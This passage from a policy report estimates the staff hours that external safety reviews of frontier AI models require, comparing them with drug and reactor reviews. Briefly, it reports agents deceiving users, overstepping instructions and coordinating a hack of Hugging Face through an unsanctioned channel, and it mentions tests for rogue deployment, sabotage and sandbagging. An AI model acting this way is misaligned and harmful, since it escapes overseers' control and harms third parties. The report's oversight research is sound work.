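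According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, the testing included four of METR's own benchmarks, two from elsewhere, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. Staff also reviewed incidents in which agents had deceived users or overstepped their instructions, including some that the companies had reported privately. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment but could not make one robust against a determined effort to shut it down.

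METR doesn't say how many of its staff worked on the report or for how many hours. It thanks employees at the companies who put "substantial effort" into a process that had no template. Any estimate of the labour therefore depends on assumptions about the team's size and which weeks to count.

The window contains 21 working days, or 168 hours for one full-time person. From the start of the window to publication there are 67 working days, or 536 hours. A small team might have one person for each of the four companies and one for the shared experiments, or five people. A large team might have three people in each of these roles, or fifteen. Five people working full-time only during the window would have spent 840 hours, and fifteen working full-time until publication would have spent 8,040. That is 210 to 2,010 hours per company.

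The true figure is probably well inside that range. METR wrote four private reports and a public one after collecting the material, so five people could hardly have finished them with no work after 16 March. But 15 full-time people looks like too many for METR's budget. METR estimated in its *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November that its risk assessment work could use about $5 million in 2026. At an assumed $400,000 a year per person with overheads, that pays for 12 or 13 people, who also had other reviews to do. METR may have borrowed staff from its other teams, though.

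If eight people worked full-time during the window and half-time from then until publication, each spent 168 + 184 = 352 hours, for a total of about 2,800 hours, or 700 per company. This is only a plausible middle figure.

Much of the work in a first exercise goes into agreeing on the process, so a repeat should take less time for the same coverage. METR hoped to repeat the exercise in late 2026 and now lists a second one for August to October. If those months are the assessment window, the second exercise lasted up to three times as long as the first, which suggests that METR widened the exercise or found the original four weeks too short.

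### Reviewing one section of a company's report

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is at the other end of the scale, since it covers a single argument. In that section, published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. An appendix to the review gives an unusually clear account of how the review proceeded.

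The review began on 6 March, when Anthropic shared a non-public supplement with "a small team" at METR, who could question Anthropic's staff in a joint chat channel. On 25 March, the 14th working day, METR sent a list of its disagreements. It sent a draft review on 14 April, the 28th working day, and two final versions on 27 April, the 37th. One version covered the report as it stood, and the other allowed for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR published both on 8 May.

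Thirty-seven working days are 296 hours for one person. If the small team was two people each working quarter-time, the review took 148 hours. If it was five people working full-time, it took 1,480. The low end seems more likely, because METR probably spent some of that time waiting for Anthropic's replies.

The section relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR objected that the lowest answer respondents could choose was a chance below 50 per cent, so even a unanimous survey couldn't show that the risk was very low. It also learned from Anthropic that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question, although the company had reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR could not have learned this from the public report alone, and corresponding with a company takes weeks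 even when it requires few reviewer-hours.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests of the model and the model's months in public use. Without that evidence, METR would probably have asked for much more information, so the same review of an unreleased model would probably have taken longer.

It also built on work from a few weeks earlier, when METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR reused the company's answers to more than two dozen questions from that review.

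Companies revise these reports, and METR reviews the new versions. It published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report, on 20 October and 5 November. If each took as long as the review above, the two together took between about 300 and 3,000 hours.

### Where the conversion goes wrong

Days of access can overstate the hours worked. Counting each of SecureBio's eight days as eight hours gives 64 hours a person, a third more than the 48 hours in six working days. A start date is even less reliable. UK AISI got Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, but testing must have stopped before launch day if the findings were to affect the developer's decision. Days of access can also understate the work, since a team with three days may work through the evenings and automated tests can run overnight unattended.

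Few reviewers work on one model full-time, and METR's clearly didn't. In the second week of March 2026, the window for the Frontier Risk Report was still open, the review of the sabotage report was about to appear, and the review of the research section had just begun. METR says that in the autumn of 2025 it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, reviewed an earlier Anthropic sabotage report, measured the capabilities of four other models, and ran a large study of software developers. If staff give half their time to a review, every figure in the conversion table halves.

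However, counting only the hours inside the window understates the total, because the reviewers used tests built earlier. METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of tasks it had already written, SecureBio used its own existing evaluations, and UK AISI could probably do its work in three days only because its sabotage tasks were ready. The next section estimates the hours spent building those tests.

The conversion also leaves out the developer's employees. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's staff set up access to two versions of the model, supplied a guide to its agent software and updated their answers to a questionnaire. Its communications and legal teams then had to approve METR's post. Anthropic's staff answered questions, read drafts and reviewed the text before publication. These people aren't available as outside reviewers, so leaving them out doesn't change the load on reviewers, but it does understate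 the total work a review takes. Waiting for an answer from a busy engineer can also add days to a review without adding many reviewer-hours.

The most serious error is to treat the hours reviewers were allowed as the hours they needed. UK AISI had about six working days to test Claude Opus 4.5 and three to test Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic described as an upgrade in almost all cases. The amount of testing needed had not halved. The time allowed depends on the developer's release schedule and what the two sides can arrange around it, so averaging it across reviews would mostly measure how rushed developers have been.

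Apollo had at most eight working days, which is 128 hours for two people or 640 for ten, and that was not enough for any formal assessment. If the further experiments had needed 20 business days, the European Code's example of an adequate period, the same teams would have spent another 320 to 1,600 hours, two and a half times what they could have spent in the first eight days.

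## Building the hours per model from its parts

Published testing windows don't show how long reviewers need, so this section lists the tasks, estimates the hours for each, and adds them up. Few of these estimates have a published source. The rest are guesses, listed individually below so that readers who disagree can change them and redo the sum.

### The work in a review

A review begins with scoping and a contract, in which the reviewers and the developer agree on which claim the review should support, which model versions the reviewers will get, what they may publish, and who may see confidential material. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Standard terms would also save hours, because the two sides now usually negotiate each contract from scratch.

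Secure set-up comes next. At UK AISI, staff work in groups that see only what their role requires, and they use separate code names for the developer and the exercise. Engineers then connect the test software to the new model and fix whatever breaks. No published source gives hours for scoping or set-up, so both values are assumptions.

Capability tests differ by domain. In cyber, the model tries to break into target systems. In biology and chemistry, experts question it on the steps of a dangerous procedure, and in AI research it attempts long software and experimental tasks. Moderate and deep reviews also cover manipulation, one of the European Code's four systemic risks. No published review splits its hours by domain, so the estimate uses the same values for each of the three technical domains and about half those values for manipulation. A human uplift study would add to these hours.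 The one Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4.6 used up to 400 participant-hours, though the participants were not reviewers.

Reviewers also have to draw out the model's best performance. UK AISI tunes prompts and tools on one set of tasks and scores the model on another, because tuning on the scored tasks would inflate the result. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that evaluators have to experiment with the software around a model to find the set-up that works best. This work has no natural stopping point, so its range of hours is among the widest in the estimate.

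Behavioural tests look for deception, sabotage, deliberate underperformance and signs that the model can tell when it is being tested. Apollo had up to eight working days to run these tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and gave no formal assessment, so the low values for this task cover only a quick check.

For attacks on safeguards, some of the values come from the formula for the chance of missing a weakness. The likely value for a limited review, 40 hours, gives a 55 per cent chance of finding a weakness that takes 50 hours to find on average. The likely value for a moderate review, 500 hours, gives a 63 per cent chance of finding one that takes 500 hours on average. The high values, 150 hours for a limited review and 1,500 for a moderate one, raise these chances to 95 per cent. The highest value for a deep review is 5,200 hours, the effort of the serious non-state attacker in the Code.

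Evaluators read transcripts to check by hand what the model did. According to the Institute for Progress, they have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it reached an answer by brute force, or failed because the question was flawed. The staffing for one such review has been published. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved, according to beSpacific's repost of METR's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

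If all three worked eight hours on each of the six days, they spent 144 hours on site, mostly studying one week of the agents' activity. They had planned to stay for two days but returned twice, partly because the data they first received had limitations. A moderate review covers transcripts from four kinds of test, so the estimate uses 300 hours, about twice as many.

A safety case is the developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough to use. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-2 auditors to verify most or all of it. METR's review of one section of Anthropic's risk report took about 148 hours under the lowest assumptions about its team. At that rate, reviewing four risks takes roughly 600 hours, which is the likely value for a moderate review. In a limited review, a reviewer reads the developer's summary and asks a few questions.

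The estimate allows four hours for each interview, one for each of two reviewers and two for preparation and notes, so the 30 interviews in a moderate review take 120 hours. The last task is the report, including the developer's check of the facts. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct errors without influencing the conclusions. They also suggest a full version for the company's board and a redacted one for the public, which means more drafting. The hours for the report are assumptions.

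Because a deep review covers the developer's security and use of computing power, auditors would also compare the developer's computing records with the models it has disclosed, to look for undisclosed training runs.

### Adding the tasks up

Each task has a low, a likely and a high value. Project planners often combine the three with a weighted average:

Expected hours = (low + 4 × likely + high) ÷ 6

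In a limited review, for example, drawing out the model's best performance has low, likely and high values of 16, 80 and 240 hours, so the expected time is (16 + 4 × 80 + 240) ÷ 6 = 96 hours. This is more than the likely value because the work can overrun by much more than it can finish early. The table gives the three values for each task but leaves out the hours reviewers spend building tests before the model arrives.

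| Task | Limited: one model, one risk | Moderate: one release, four risks | Deep: one developer, one year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping and contract | 8 / 24 / 80 | 40 / 100 / 300 | 100 / 300 / 800 | Assumed |
| Secure set-up | 8 / 24 / 80 | 60 / 160 / 400 | 300 / 800 / 2,000 | Assumed |
| Capability tests: one chosen domain | 16 / 60 / 200 | – | – | Guided by observed reviews |
| Capability tests: cyber | – | 100 / 300 / 800 | 400 / 1,000 / 2,500 | Assumed |
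| Capability tests: biological and chemical | – | 100 / 300 / 800 | 400 / 1,000 / 2,500 | Assumed |
| Capability tests: AI research | – | 100 / 300 / 800 | 400 / 1,000 / 2,500 | Assumed |
| Capability tests: manipulation | – | 60 / 160 / 400 | 200 / 500 / 1,200 | Assumed |
| Drawing out best performance | 16 / 80 / 240 | 200 / 600 / 1,600 | 800 / 2,000 / 5,000 | Assumed |
| Tests of behaviour | 0 / 16 / 80 | 120 / 320 / 800 | 600 / 1,600 / 4,000 | Assumed |
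| Attacks on safeguards | 0 / 40 / 150 | 150 / 500 / 1,500 | 600 / 1,800 / 5,200 | Limited and moderate calculated; deep high value from the Code, rest assumed |
| Reading transcripts | 8 / 40 / 160 | 100 / 300 / 800 | 500 / 1,800 / 5,000 | Moderate guided by the OpenAI investigation; rest assumed |
| Checking the safety case | 0 / 8 / 40 | 150 / 600 / 1,500 | 500 / 1,500 / 4,000 | Moderate guided by METR's review; rest assumed |
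| Interviews | 0 / 12 / 40 | 40 / 120 / 300 | 300 / 1,000 / 2,500 | Assumed, at four hours each |
| Security and computing records | – | – | 600 / 2,000 / 5,000 | Assumed |
| Report and fact-check | 16 / 40 / 120 | 120 / 300 / 700 | 300 / 800 / 2,000 | Assumed |
| **Sum** | 72 / 344 / 1,190 | 1,340 / 4,060 / 10,700 | 6,000 / 17,100 / 44,200 | |
| **Expected hours** | **440** | **4,700** | **19,800** | |

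The expected hours are consistent with the calendar time for each depth of review. A limited review of 440 hours takes about three people for 20 business days. A moderate review of 4,700 hours takes about five people for six months or 16 people for two months. A deep review takes 11 people for a full year.

Adding up all the low values and all the high values gives too wide a range, because the tasks in one review are very unlikely to all take their fewest or most hours. A common rule of thumb puts the standard deviation of each task's hours at a sixth of the difference between its low and high values. If the tasks' hours varied independently, overruns on some would partly offset time saved on others, and a limited review would nearly always take between about 310 and 570 hours.

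The hours for each task are probably not independent. A surprising jump in a model's capabilities gives the reviewers more transcripts to read, more safeguards to attack and a longer report to write. If every task overruns together, the standard deviations add up directly. The range within two standard deviations of the expected value is then 70 to 810 hours for a limited review, 1,600 to 7,800 for a moderate one and 7,000 to 32,500 for a deep one. The estimate uses these wider ranges.

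The range for a limited review overlaps heavily with the 50 to 1,200 hours of the observed reviews. The overlap is weak support for the estimate, since those reviews guided some of the values in the table.

### Building a test once and using it many times

UK AISI researches, designs and approves its evaluations before it connects the model it is going to test. Staff write down the method, the scoring rules and the kinds of conclusion they expect, and even draft the report of results. They also run the automated tests periodically on public models, so that they have something to compare a new model with. All of this takes hours that don't appear in any testing window, and reviewers can spread most of them over several reviews:

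Hours per review = fixed hours ÷ number of reviews + hours per use

Few documented figures exist for the fixed hours. An informal figure of roughly 10,000 hours for developing one suite of automated tests has circulated since about 2024, without a published breakdown. The best public budget is the Institute for Progress's proposal to give an enlarged version of the American centre, then still called CAISI, $24.6 million a year for building evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field. Building therefore costs about 1.8 times as much as running, though the money for building also pays for standards. The ratio should fall with time, because the institute expects to move staff to other work after the first wave of tests.

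The estimate assumes that one suite covering one domain requires 10,000 hours. If each suite serves 20 reviews, each review's share is 500 hours, slightly more than the 440 hours it takes to carry out a limited review. The institute's ratio of 1.8 would instead imply about 13 reviews per suite.

| Reviews that share one suite | Fixed hours per review | Hours per use | Total for a limited review |
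|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 440 | 10,440 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 440 | 2,440 |
| 20 | 500 | 440 | 940 |
| 50 | 200 | 440 | 640 |

A test suite can serve more reviews the longer it stays hard enough for new models. The Institute for Progress expects tests to run for many years before they need major updates, but METR's experience suggests a shorter life. The tasks behind METR's original time-horizon estimates mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, and by late 2025 frontier models could complete many of them, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

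Evaluation methods, like tasks, become outdated as models improve. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that extending the approach METR used for GPT-5 to rapidly improving models would take considerable work. The institute's forecast is more plausible for tests that compare a model with a fixed standard, such as whether it can explain a known laboratory procedure. But once most models pass such a test, it no longer shows which are more dangerous.

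The estimate assumes that a suite lasts two years and that reviewers use it on ten releases a year, for a total of 20 reviews. If it lasts only one year, the fixed hours per limited review double to 1,000. They also rise when reviewers duplicate each other's work. If four organisations each build a private suite for the same domain and share the 20 reviews equally, each suite serves five reviews and the fixed hours rise to 2,000 per review. Some duplication is worthwhile, because two teams with different tests can catch each other's errors, and a suite that circulates widely may end up in a model's training data.

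A moderate review uses four suites, one for each risk, so its share of the fixed hours is 2,000. For deep reviews, the estimate assumes that the four suites serve five developers for two years, which spreads their combined 40,000 hours over ten yearly reviews, at 4,000 hours each. Moderate and deep reviewers also write new tests for particular models, but the table of tasks already includes those hours.

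### What auditors would charge

Prices are another check on the totals. Brundage and colleagues put AAL-1 at around $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 at around $1 million or more, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 at several million dollars a year. They call these loose estimates with very high uncertainty, so the figures are not evidence of what anyone has paid.

Converting a price to hours requires the full cost of a reviewer. The Institute for Progress starts from a salary of $195,200, the top step of the ordinary federal scale for senior staff in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8, a ratio from NIST's budget, to cover the employer's other costs, and arrives at about $350,000 per technical person-year. Over 1,800 hours, that is $194 an hour. The institute acknowledges that the flat salary is too low for senior technical staff. At the $400,000 assumed above for METR's staff, an hour costs $222.

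The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, charged applicants an even higher rate in fiscal 2024. The rate was $317 per hour of staff work and included indirect costs, according to the NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025).

| Price | Hours at $194 | Hours at $222 | Hours at $317 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, $300,000 | 1,500 | 1,350 | 950 |
| AAL-1, $600,000 | 3,100 | 2,700 | 1,900 |
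| AAL-2, $1 million | 5,100 | 4,500 | 3,150 |
| AAL-3, if "several" means $3–5 million a year | 15,400–25,700 | 13,500–22,500 | 9,500–15,800 |

These figures assume that the whole price pays for labour, but auditors also have to buy computing. For example, *AutoformBench* (2026) tests how well AI systems translate advanced mathematics into a form that a computer can check. Running nine models once on each of its 341 tasks cost $125,606 in payments to the models' providers. That is about $14,000 per model, the price of about 72 reviewer-hours at $194 an hour.

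A safety reviewer would probably run each task several times to measure how often the model succeeds. Five runs would cost about $70,000 per model, between an eighth and a quarter of the price of an AAL-1 audit. Some developers may give reviewers free use of the model, which would remove most of this cost.

Failed attempts accounted for 62 per cent of the spending on *AutoformBench*. More than half of the money went on tasks that at most one of the nine models could solve. Tests of dangerous capabilities also have to include tasks at the limit of what models can do, so reviewers should expect to spend a good part of their computing budget on runs that fail. Brundage and colleagues think that automation and shared infrastructure could lower audit prices, but that auditors may then spend more on computing as the stakes rise.

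At $194 an hour, the prices agree fairly well with the hours added up from the tasks. Limited reviews of all four risks take 1,760 hours excluding test building and 3,760 including it, and the AAL-1 prices convert to between 1,500 and 3,100 hours. A moderate review takes 4,700 hours excluding test building and 6,700 including it, and $1 million buys 5,100. The agreement is poorer at higher rates. At $317 an hour, $1 million pays for less than half of the 6,700 hours, which would cost $2.1 million, though Brundage and colleagues give $1 million as a starting point.

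Two rough estimates can agree and still both be wrong. For instance, both could be too low if reviewers need much more time to draw out frontier models' abilities than anyone has yet given them.

### Drug and reactor reviews

Drug and nuclear reactor regulators have reviewed complicated products for decades and keep records of the cost. Those records show how much labour a government will put into a review when it can refuse permission to sell the product.

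The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent $290.4 million in fiscal 2024 reviewing 76 applications for new drugs and biological products, according to its *Fee Rate for Using a Priority Review Voucher in Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). That averages $3.8 million per application, or about 19,700 hours at $194 an hour. This is almost the same as the expected hours for a year's deep review of an AI developer, excluding the time to build tests.

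The FDA also splits its average into standard reviews, which ordinarily take ten months, and priority reviews, which take six. It has never tracked the cost of priority reviews separately, so it assumes that cost rises in proportion to speed, by a factor of 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67, and cites published research that supports a factor between 1.48 and 2.35. At a factor of 1.67, a standard review costs about $2.8 million and a priority review about $4.7 million, or roughly 14,300 and 24,000 hours at $194 an hour.

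If rushing has a similar effect on AI reviewers, shortening a limited review from 20 business days to 12 would make it take about 730 hours instead of 440. Nobody has measured this for AI, but a short testing window doesn't necessarily save labour, since it may require more reviewers, who then have to coordinate.

The NRC reports that six completed reviews of reactor designs took between 108,000 and 257,104 staff hours. The average was 179,395 hours, or about 100 person-years. That average is about 27 times the hours for a moderate AI review with its share of test-building. The NRC figures exclude meetings before the application and at least some contractor work. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, announced that the first phase of its design review took 115,000 hours.

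The NRC also reviews changes to existing licences, and these reviews are much closer in scale to limited AI reviews. They took 263 hours on average but ranged from 30 to 1,819, a factor of about 60, even though the regulator had long experience of this work. The range for a limited AI review, from 70 to 810 hours, spans a factor of about 12. That is probably too narrow for any single review, though it may be reasonable for the average of many.

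NuScale submitted its application to the NRC at the end of 2016, before it had finished testing some new safety features, and then redesigned parts of the emergency cooling system during the review. NRC staff had to examine the new data and redo earlier work, according to the agency's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022). Reviewers of an AI model can lose hours the same way when the developer sends them an early version and then keeps training it. They must either repeat tests on the final version or assume that the differences don't matter.

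The NRC also criticized its own planning. It met its 42-month schedule but gave NuScale no estimate of the hours. Its internal estimates were too low, and its software did not link the hours spent in each technical field to the progress made there. Late in the review, staff estimated the hours for the remaining phases in detail, checked the estimates every two weeks, and finished within them. To follow the NRC's example, an AI reviewer would have to start by recording hours by task.

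Dividing the work by specialism also wasted time. Each NRC division reviewed its own part of the design, and some reviewers spent too long on minor points because they did not know how much their part mattered to overall safety. The NRC now recommends a smaller team from several fields that starts working together before the application arrives. An AI review with separate cyber, biology and behaviour teams could easily have the same problem, which is one reason for the estimate to give scoping its own hours, even in a limited review.

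The review of NuScale's next design is a rough parallel to the review of a variant, a model that a developer derives from an earlier one. NuScale based its US460 reactor partly on the design that the NRC had already certified. The NRC accepted the application in July 2023 and finished its safety evaluation in May 2025 (NRC, 2025). The review took 22 months, compared with 42 for the first design, and cost less than the NRC had budgeted. Some of the saving probably came from the improved planning, so it's unclear how much time reviewers saved because the designs were similar. Still, the case suggests that even a derived product can need a substantial review.

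In both industries, unlike in AI, the company supplies most of the evidence and the regulator checks it. NuScale spent over 2 million hours and $500 million developing the information for its application, according to Electricity Forum's *US NRC issues final safety evaluation for NuScale SMR*. That is about 11 hours of preparation for every hour the NRC spends on an average design review. AI reviewers receive much less finished evidence and run many of the tests themselves, so they may need more hours to reach the same confidence about a comparable question.

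The timescales also differ. When the NRC sent NuScale questions, the company asked for 60 days to answer instead of the 30 that the staff had proposed, and it still missed the longer deadline about 30 per cent of the time. Most AI testing windows are shorter than 60 days. A certified reactor design or a drug can stay in use for decades, so one large review covers many years of use. A frontier model is overtaken within about a year. Spending 179,395 hours on each release would take far more reviewer-hours per year of use, and the model would be obsolete before the reviewers finished.

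AI also has no agreed standard for when reviewers have done enough. The NRC works towards "reasonable assurance" of safety, backed by detailed rules and precedents, and can ask for more evidence until it is satisfied. An AI reviewer who runs out of time usually has to report whatever the tests have shown. Review hours in the mature industries therefore can't set a target for AI, but a moderate review of 4,700 hours looks modest beside the FDA's, which takes about four times as many hours for the average drug.

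### Hours for each depth

The final ranges add the fixed hours for tests to the hours per use. They are based on the assumption that a test suite takes 10,000 hours and serves 20 releases, or ten yearly reviews of whole developers.

| Depth | Hours per use, expected (range) | Share of test-building | Total, expected (range) | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 440 (70–810) | 500 | 940 (570–1,310) | One model, one risk |
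| Moderate | 4,700 (1,600–7,800) | 2,000 | 6,700 (3,600–9,800) | One release, four risks |
| Deep | 19,800 (7,000–32,500) | 4,000 | 23,800 (11,000–36,500) | One developer for one year |

At $194 an hour, the expected totals come to about $180,000, $1.3 million and $4.6 million. The ranges don't include uncertainty about a suite's cost or useful life, which matters most for limited reviews. If a suite served only five reviews, a limited review would take about 2,400 hours.

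An estimate of the load on reviewers must either include test-building in the hours needed and the test builders' time in the hours available, or leave out both.

Four limited reviews, one for each risk, take up to 3,760 hours, a little more than half as many as a moderate review. They leave out the grey-box work and most of the checks on the developer's own evidence. A single organisation doing all four would need somewhat less time, because scoping and set-up would overlap.

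A deep review takes 23,800 hours and covers everything a developer does in a year. For a developer with four major releases, that is about 6,000 hours per release, slightly less than a moderate review of each would take. A developer with only one major release would need the full 23,800 hours, because the auditors would still have to examine its security, internal models and management.

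## Counting the models and deployments due for review each year

The number of reviews due in a year depends on how many developers the rule covers, how many new models each one releases, how many variants of them it makes, and how many models it uses internally. Some models and variants need much less reviewing than others, so each gets a weight equal to the share of a full review it needs.

Reviews due = D × (n × wₙ + v × wᵥ + i × wᵢ)

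D is the number of developers. For the average developer, n, v and i are the numbers of new models, variants and internal deployments in the year, and each w is the average weight for that group. A weight of 1 means one moderate review. If a regulator chose limited reviews instead, it would need four per model, one for each risk. The number of deep reviews is D.

### Which developers to include

One ready-made list is the companies that have published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to manage catastrophic risks from their models. Twelve companies had published one when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. Many commitments were too vague for outsiders to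 predict what a company would do, so the frameworks can't be relied on to show when a review is due.

The list also matches the frontier poorly. It includes Cohere, which mainly sells models to businesses and is probably more than a year behind the best, the cut-off that Brundage and colleagues use. It includes no Chinese companies, and any company can stay off it by publishing nothing.

Counting signatories of the EU Code has the same weakness, because signing is voluntary. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues. They still have to comply with the AI Act in some other way, so the Act's threshold covers more developers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

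California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to Stelling and colleagues, these large developers must publish a framework that also covers internal use, and face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. SB 53 doesn't require outside review, but large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model.

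New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it, covered companies based on their spending on computing instead of their revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law more closely, with the same $500 million revenue threshold. The two laws should therefore cover nearly the same companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI almost certainly qualify, and Microsoft and Amazon may too.

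All these thresholds can miss models that need review. A revenue test probably misses DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with strong models and modest sales. Brundage and colleagues warn that a threshold based on the computing used for the first stage of training is becoming less useful, since developers now get much of the improvement from later training and from letting a model compute for longer on each answer. A test of general capability can miss a specialised model that scores poorly overall but is dangerous in one field.

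The estimate uses three lists of developers. The shortest has the five American companies that almost certainly meet the Californian threshold. The middle list adds three developers whose models Anthropic (2026) included in a comparison of how well models resist hidden instructions: Alibaba (Qwen 3.8), DeepSeek (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and Z.ai (GLM-5.3). The longest list adds the seven other companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues, for a total of 15 developers.

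Including Chinese developers means counting reviews that may be hard to arrange. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of a Chinese system before its release, and they cite data laws and political sensitivities on both sides as obstacles. But many Chinese models have public weights, so reviewers can test them after release without the developer's permission.

### What the developers released in 2026

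In the table below, "gain" marks a model that was more capable overall than anything its developer had previously offered, even to selected customers. "Other" marks any other new general-purpose model. The table leaves out models made only for images, speech or transcription. Most of the dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes*, OpenAI's *Changelog* and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

| First offered, 2026 | Developer | Model | Kind |
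|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gain |
| 5 February | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gain |
| 17 February | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Other |
| 19 February | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gain |
| 3 March | OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Instant | Other |
| 5 March | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | Gain |
| 17 March | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 mini and nano | Other (2) |
| Early April | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Gain |
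| 16 April | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Other |
| 23 April | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Gain |
| By late May | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Instant | Other |
| 28 May | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | Other |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Gain; new safeguards |
| 26 June | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Gain; other (2) |
| 30 June | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | Other |
| 24 July | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Other |
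| 7 August | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Cyber | Specialised |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Gain; new safeguards |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Gain |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Other |
| 28 September | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Other |
| 29 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | Other |
| By October | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Other (2) |
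| By October | Google | Gemini 4 | Gain |
| 7 October | Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Other |
| 26 October | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | Other |
| Autumn | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-Rosalind-6 | Specialised (2) |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | Gain; new safeguards |
| November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Gain; other |

Some of these labels involve judgement. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are "other" because they came after a stronger model, Mythos Preview, which *Behold Mythos!* reports went only to selected organisations from early April. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 5 "does not advance our capability frontier" and made the same point about Opus 5. Opus 5.5 is the closest call, because Anthropic calls it its new leading model but puts it level with Fable 5.1 on most work.

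OpenAI's models are easier to label. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) presents GPT-5.5 as the company's smartest model yet, and the company's president called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI described GPT-6.1 Sol as close to Astra, and *Versjonsmerknader*, the Norwegian edition of OpenAI's release notes, describes GPT-6.1 Terra as a fast, efficient model.

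Anthropic's 12 launches with exact dates had a median interval of 21 days, with a range of six to 58 days. OpenAI's nine launches of new general-purpose models with exact dates had a median interval of 26.5 days. The real figure is probably lower, because GPT-5.5 Instant and the first GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which have no exact dates, launched between the dated models. For the two companies together, the median interval was 12 days.

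The EU Code gives 20 business days, or four calendar weeks, as an example of a testing window. Seven of the 11 intervals between Anthropic's launches were shorter than that. A team that spent 20 business days reviewing each model would usually have received the next one before finishing the previous one.

The gains came more slowly, with both companies advancing their own frontier roughly every two months. That leaves enough time for a 20-day review but not for the longer moderate reviews, which last up to six months. OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra on 23 November, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, four and a half months after their general release. A six-month review that began on release day would still have been weeks from finishing.

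Launches also bunch together. The two companies made six launches with exact dates between 1 September and 7 October, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna probably came out in the same weeks. From 25 July to the end of August, their only new model was GPT-5.6 Cyber. In September, Constellation Research judged in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI had fallen behind the pace of its rivals, but the intervals between launches support this only weakly. OpenAI's tiers may add to the number of launches. According to 9to5Mac, the company said that Sol, Terra and Luna "can advance on their own cadence". All three GPT-5.6 versions came out on one day, but the GPT-6.1 versions of Sol and Terra came out four weeks apart.

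OpenAI and Anthropic account for nearly all of the table. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came out on 19 February, according to *AI Model Tracker* (2026), and Gemini 4 followed by October. The estimate assumes that Google, Meta, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai each released three gains and three other models in the year. That is about half the rate of gains at OpenAI and Anthropic, and is probably too low for Google and too high for Meta.

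### What makes a review due

A rule that every new model needs a review is easy to apply, because anyone can see when a company announces a model. But it treats Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for high-volume work, the same as Mythos 5.2. Under this rule, OpenAI and Anthropic alone would have had 30 reviews due by early December. Brundage and colleagues worry that a rule that creates a lot of demand for audits also encourages auditors to do quick, low-quality ones.

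If the rule requires a gain in capability, the number falls to 11. Such a rule tracks danger more closely and could use a developer's own risk levels. For example, GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model that the company classed as having critical cyber capability, according to Constellation Research. But someone has to measure the gain before anyone knows whether a review is due. At present the developer does this, and it has an interest in finding a small gain. As a possible remedy, Brundage and colleagues mention having the cases sorted by technically knowledgeable regulators who can quickly grant exemptions.

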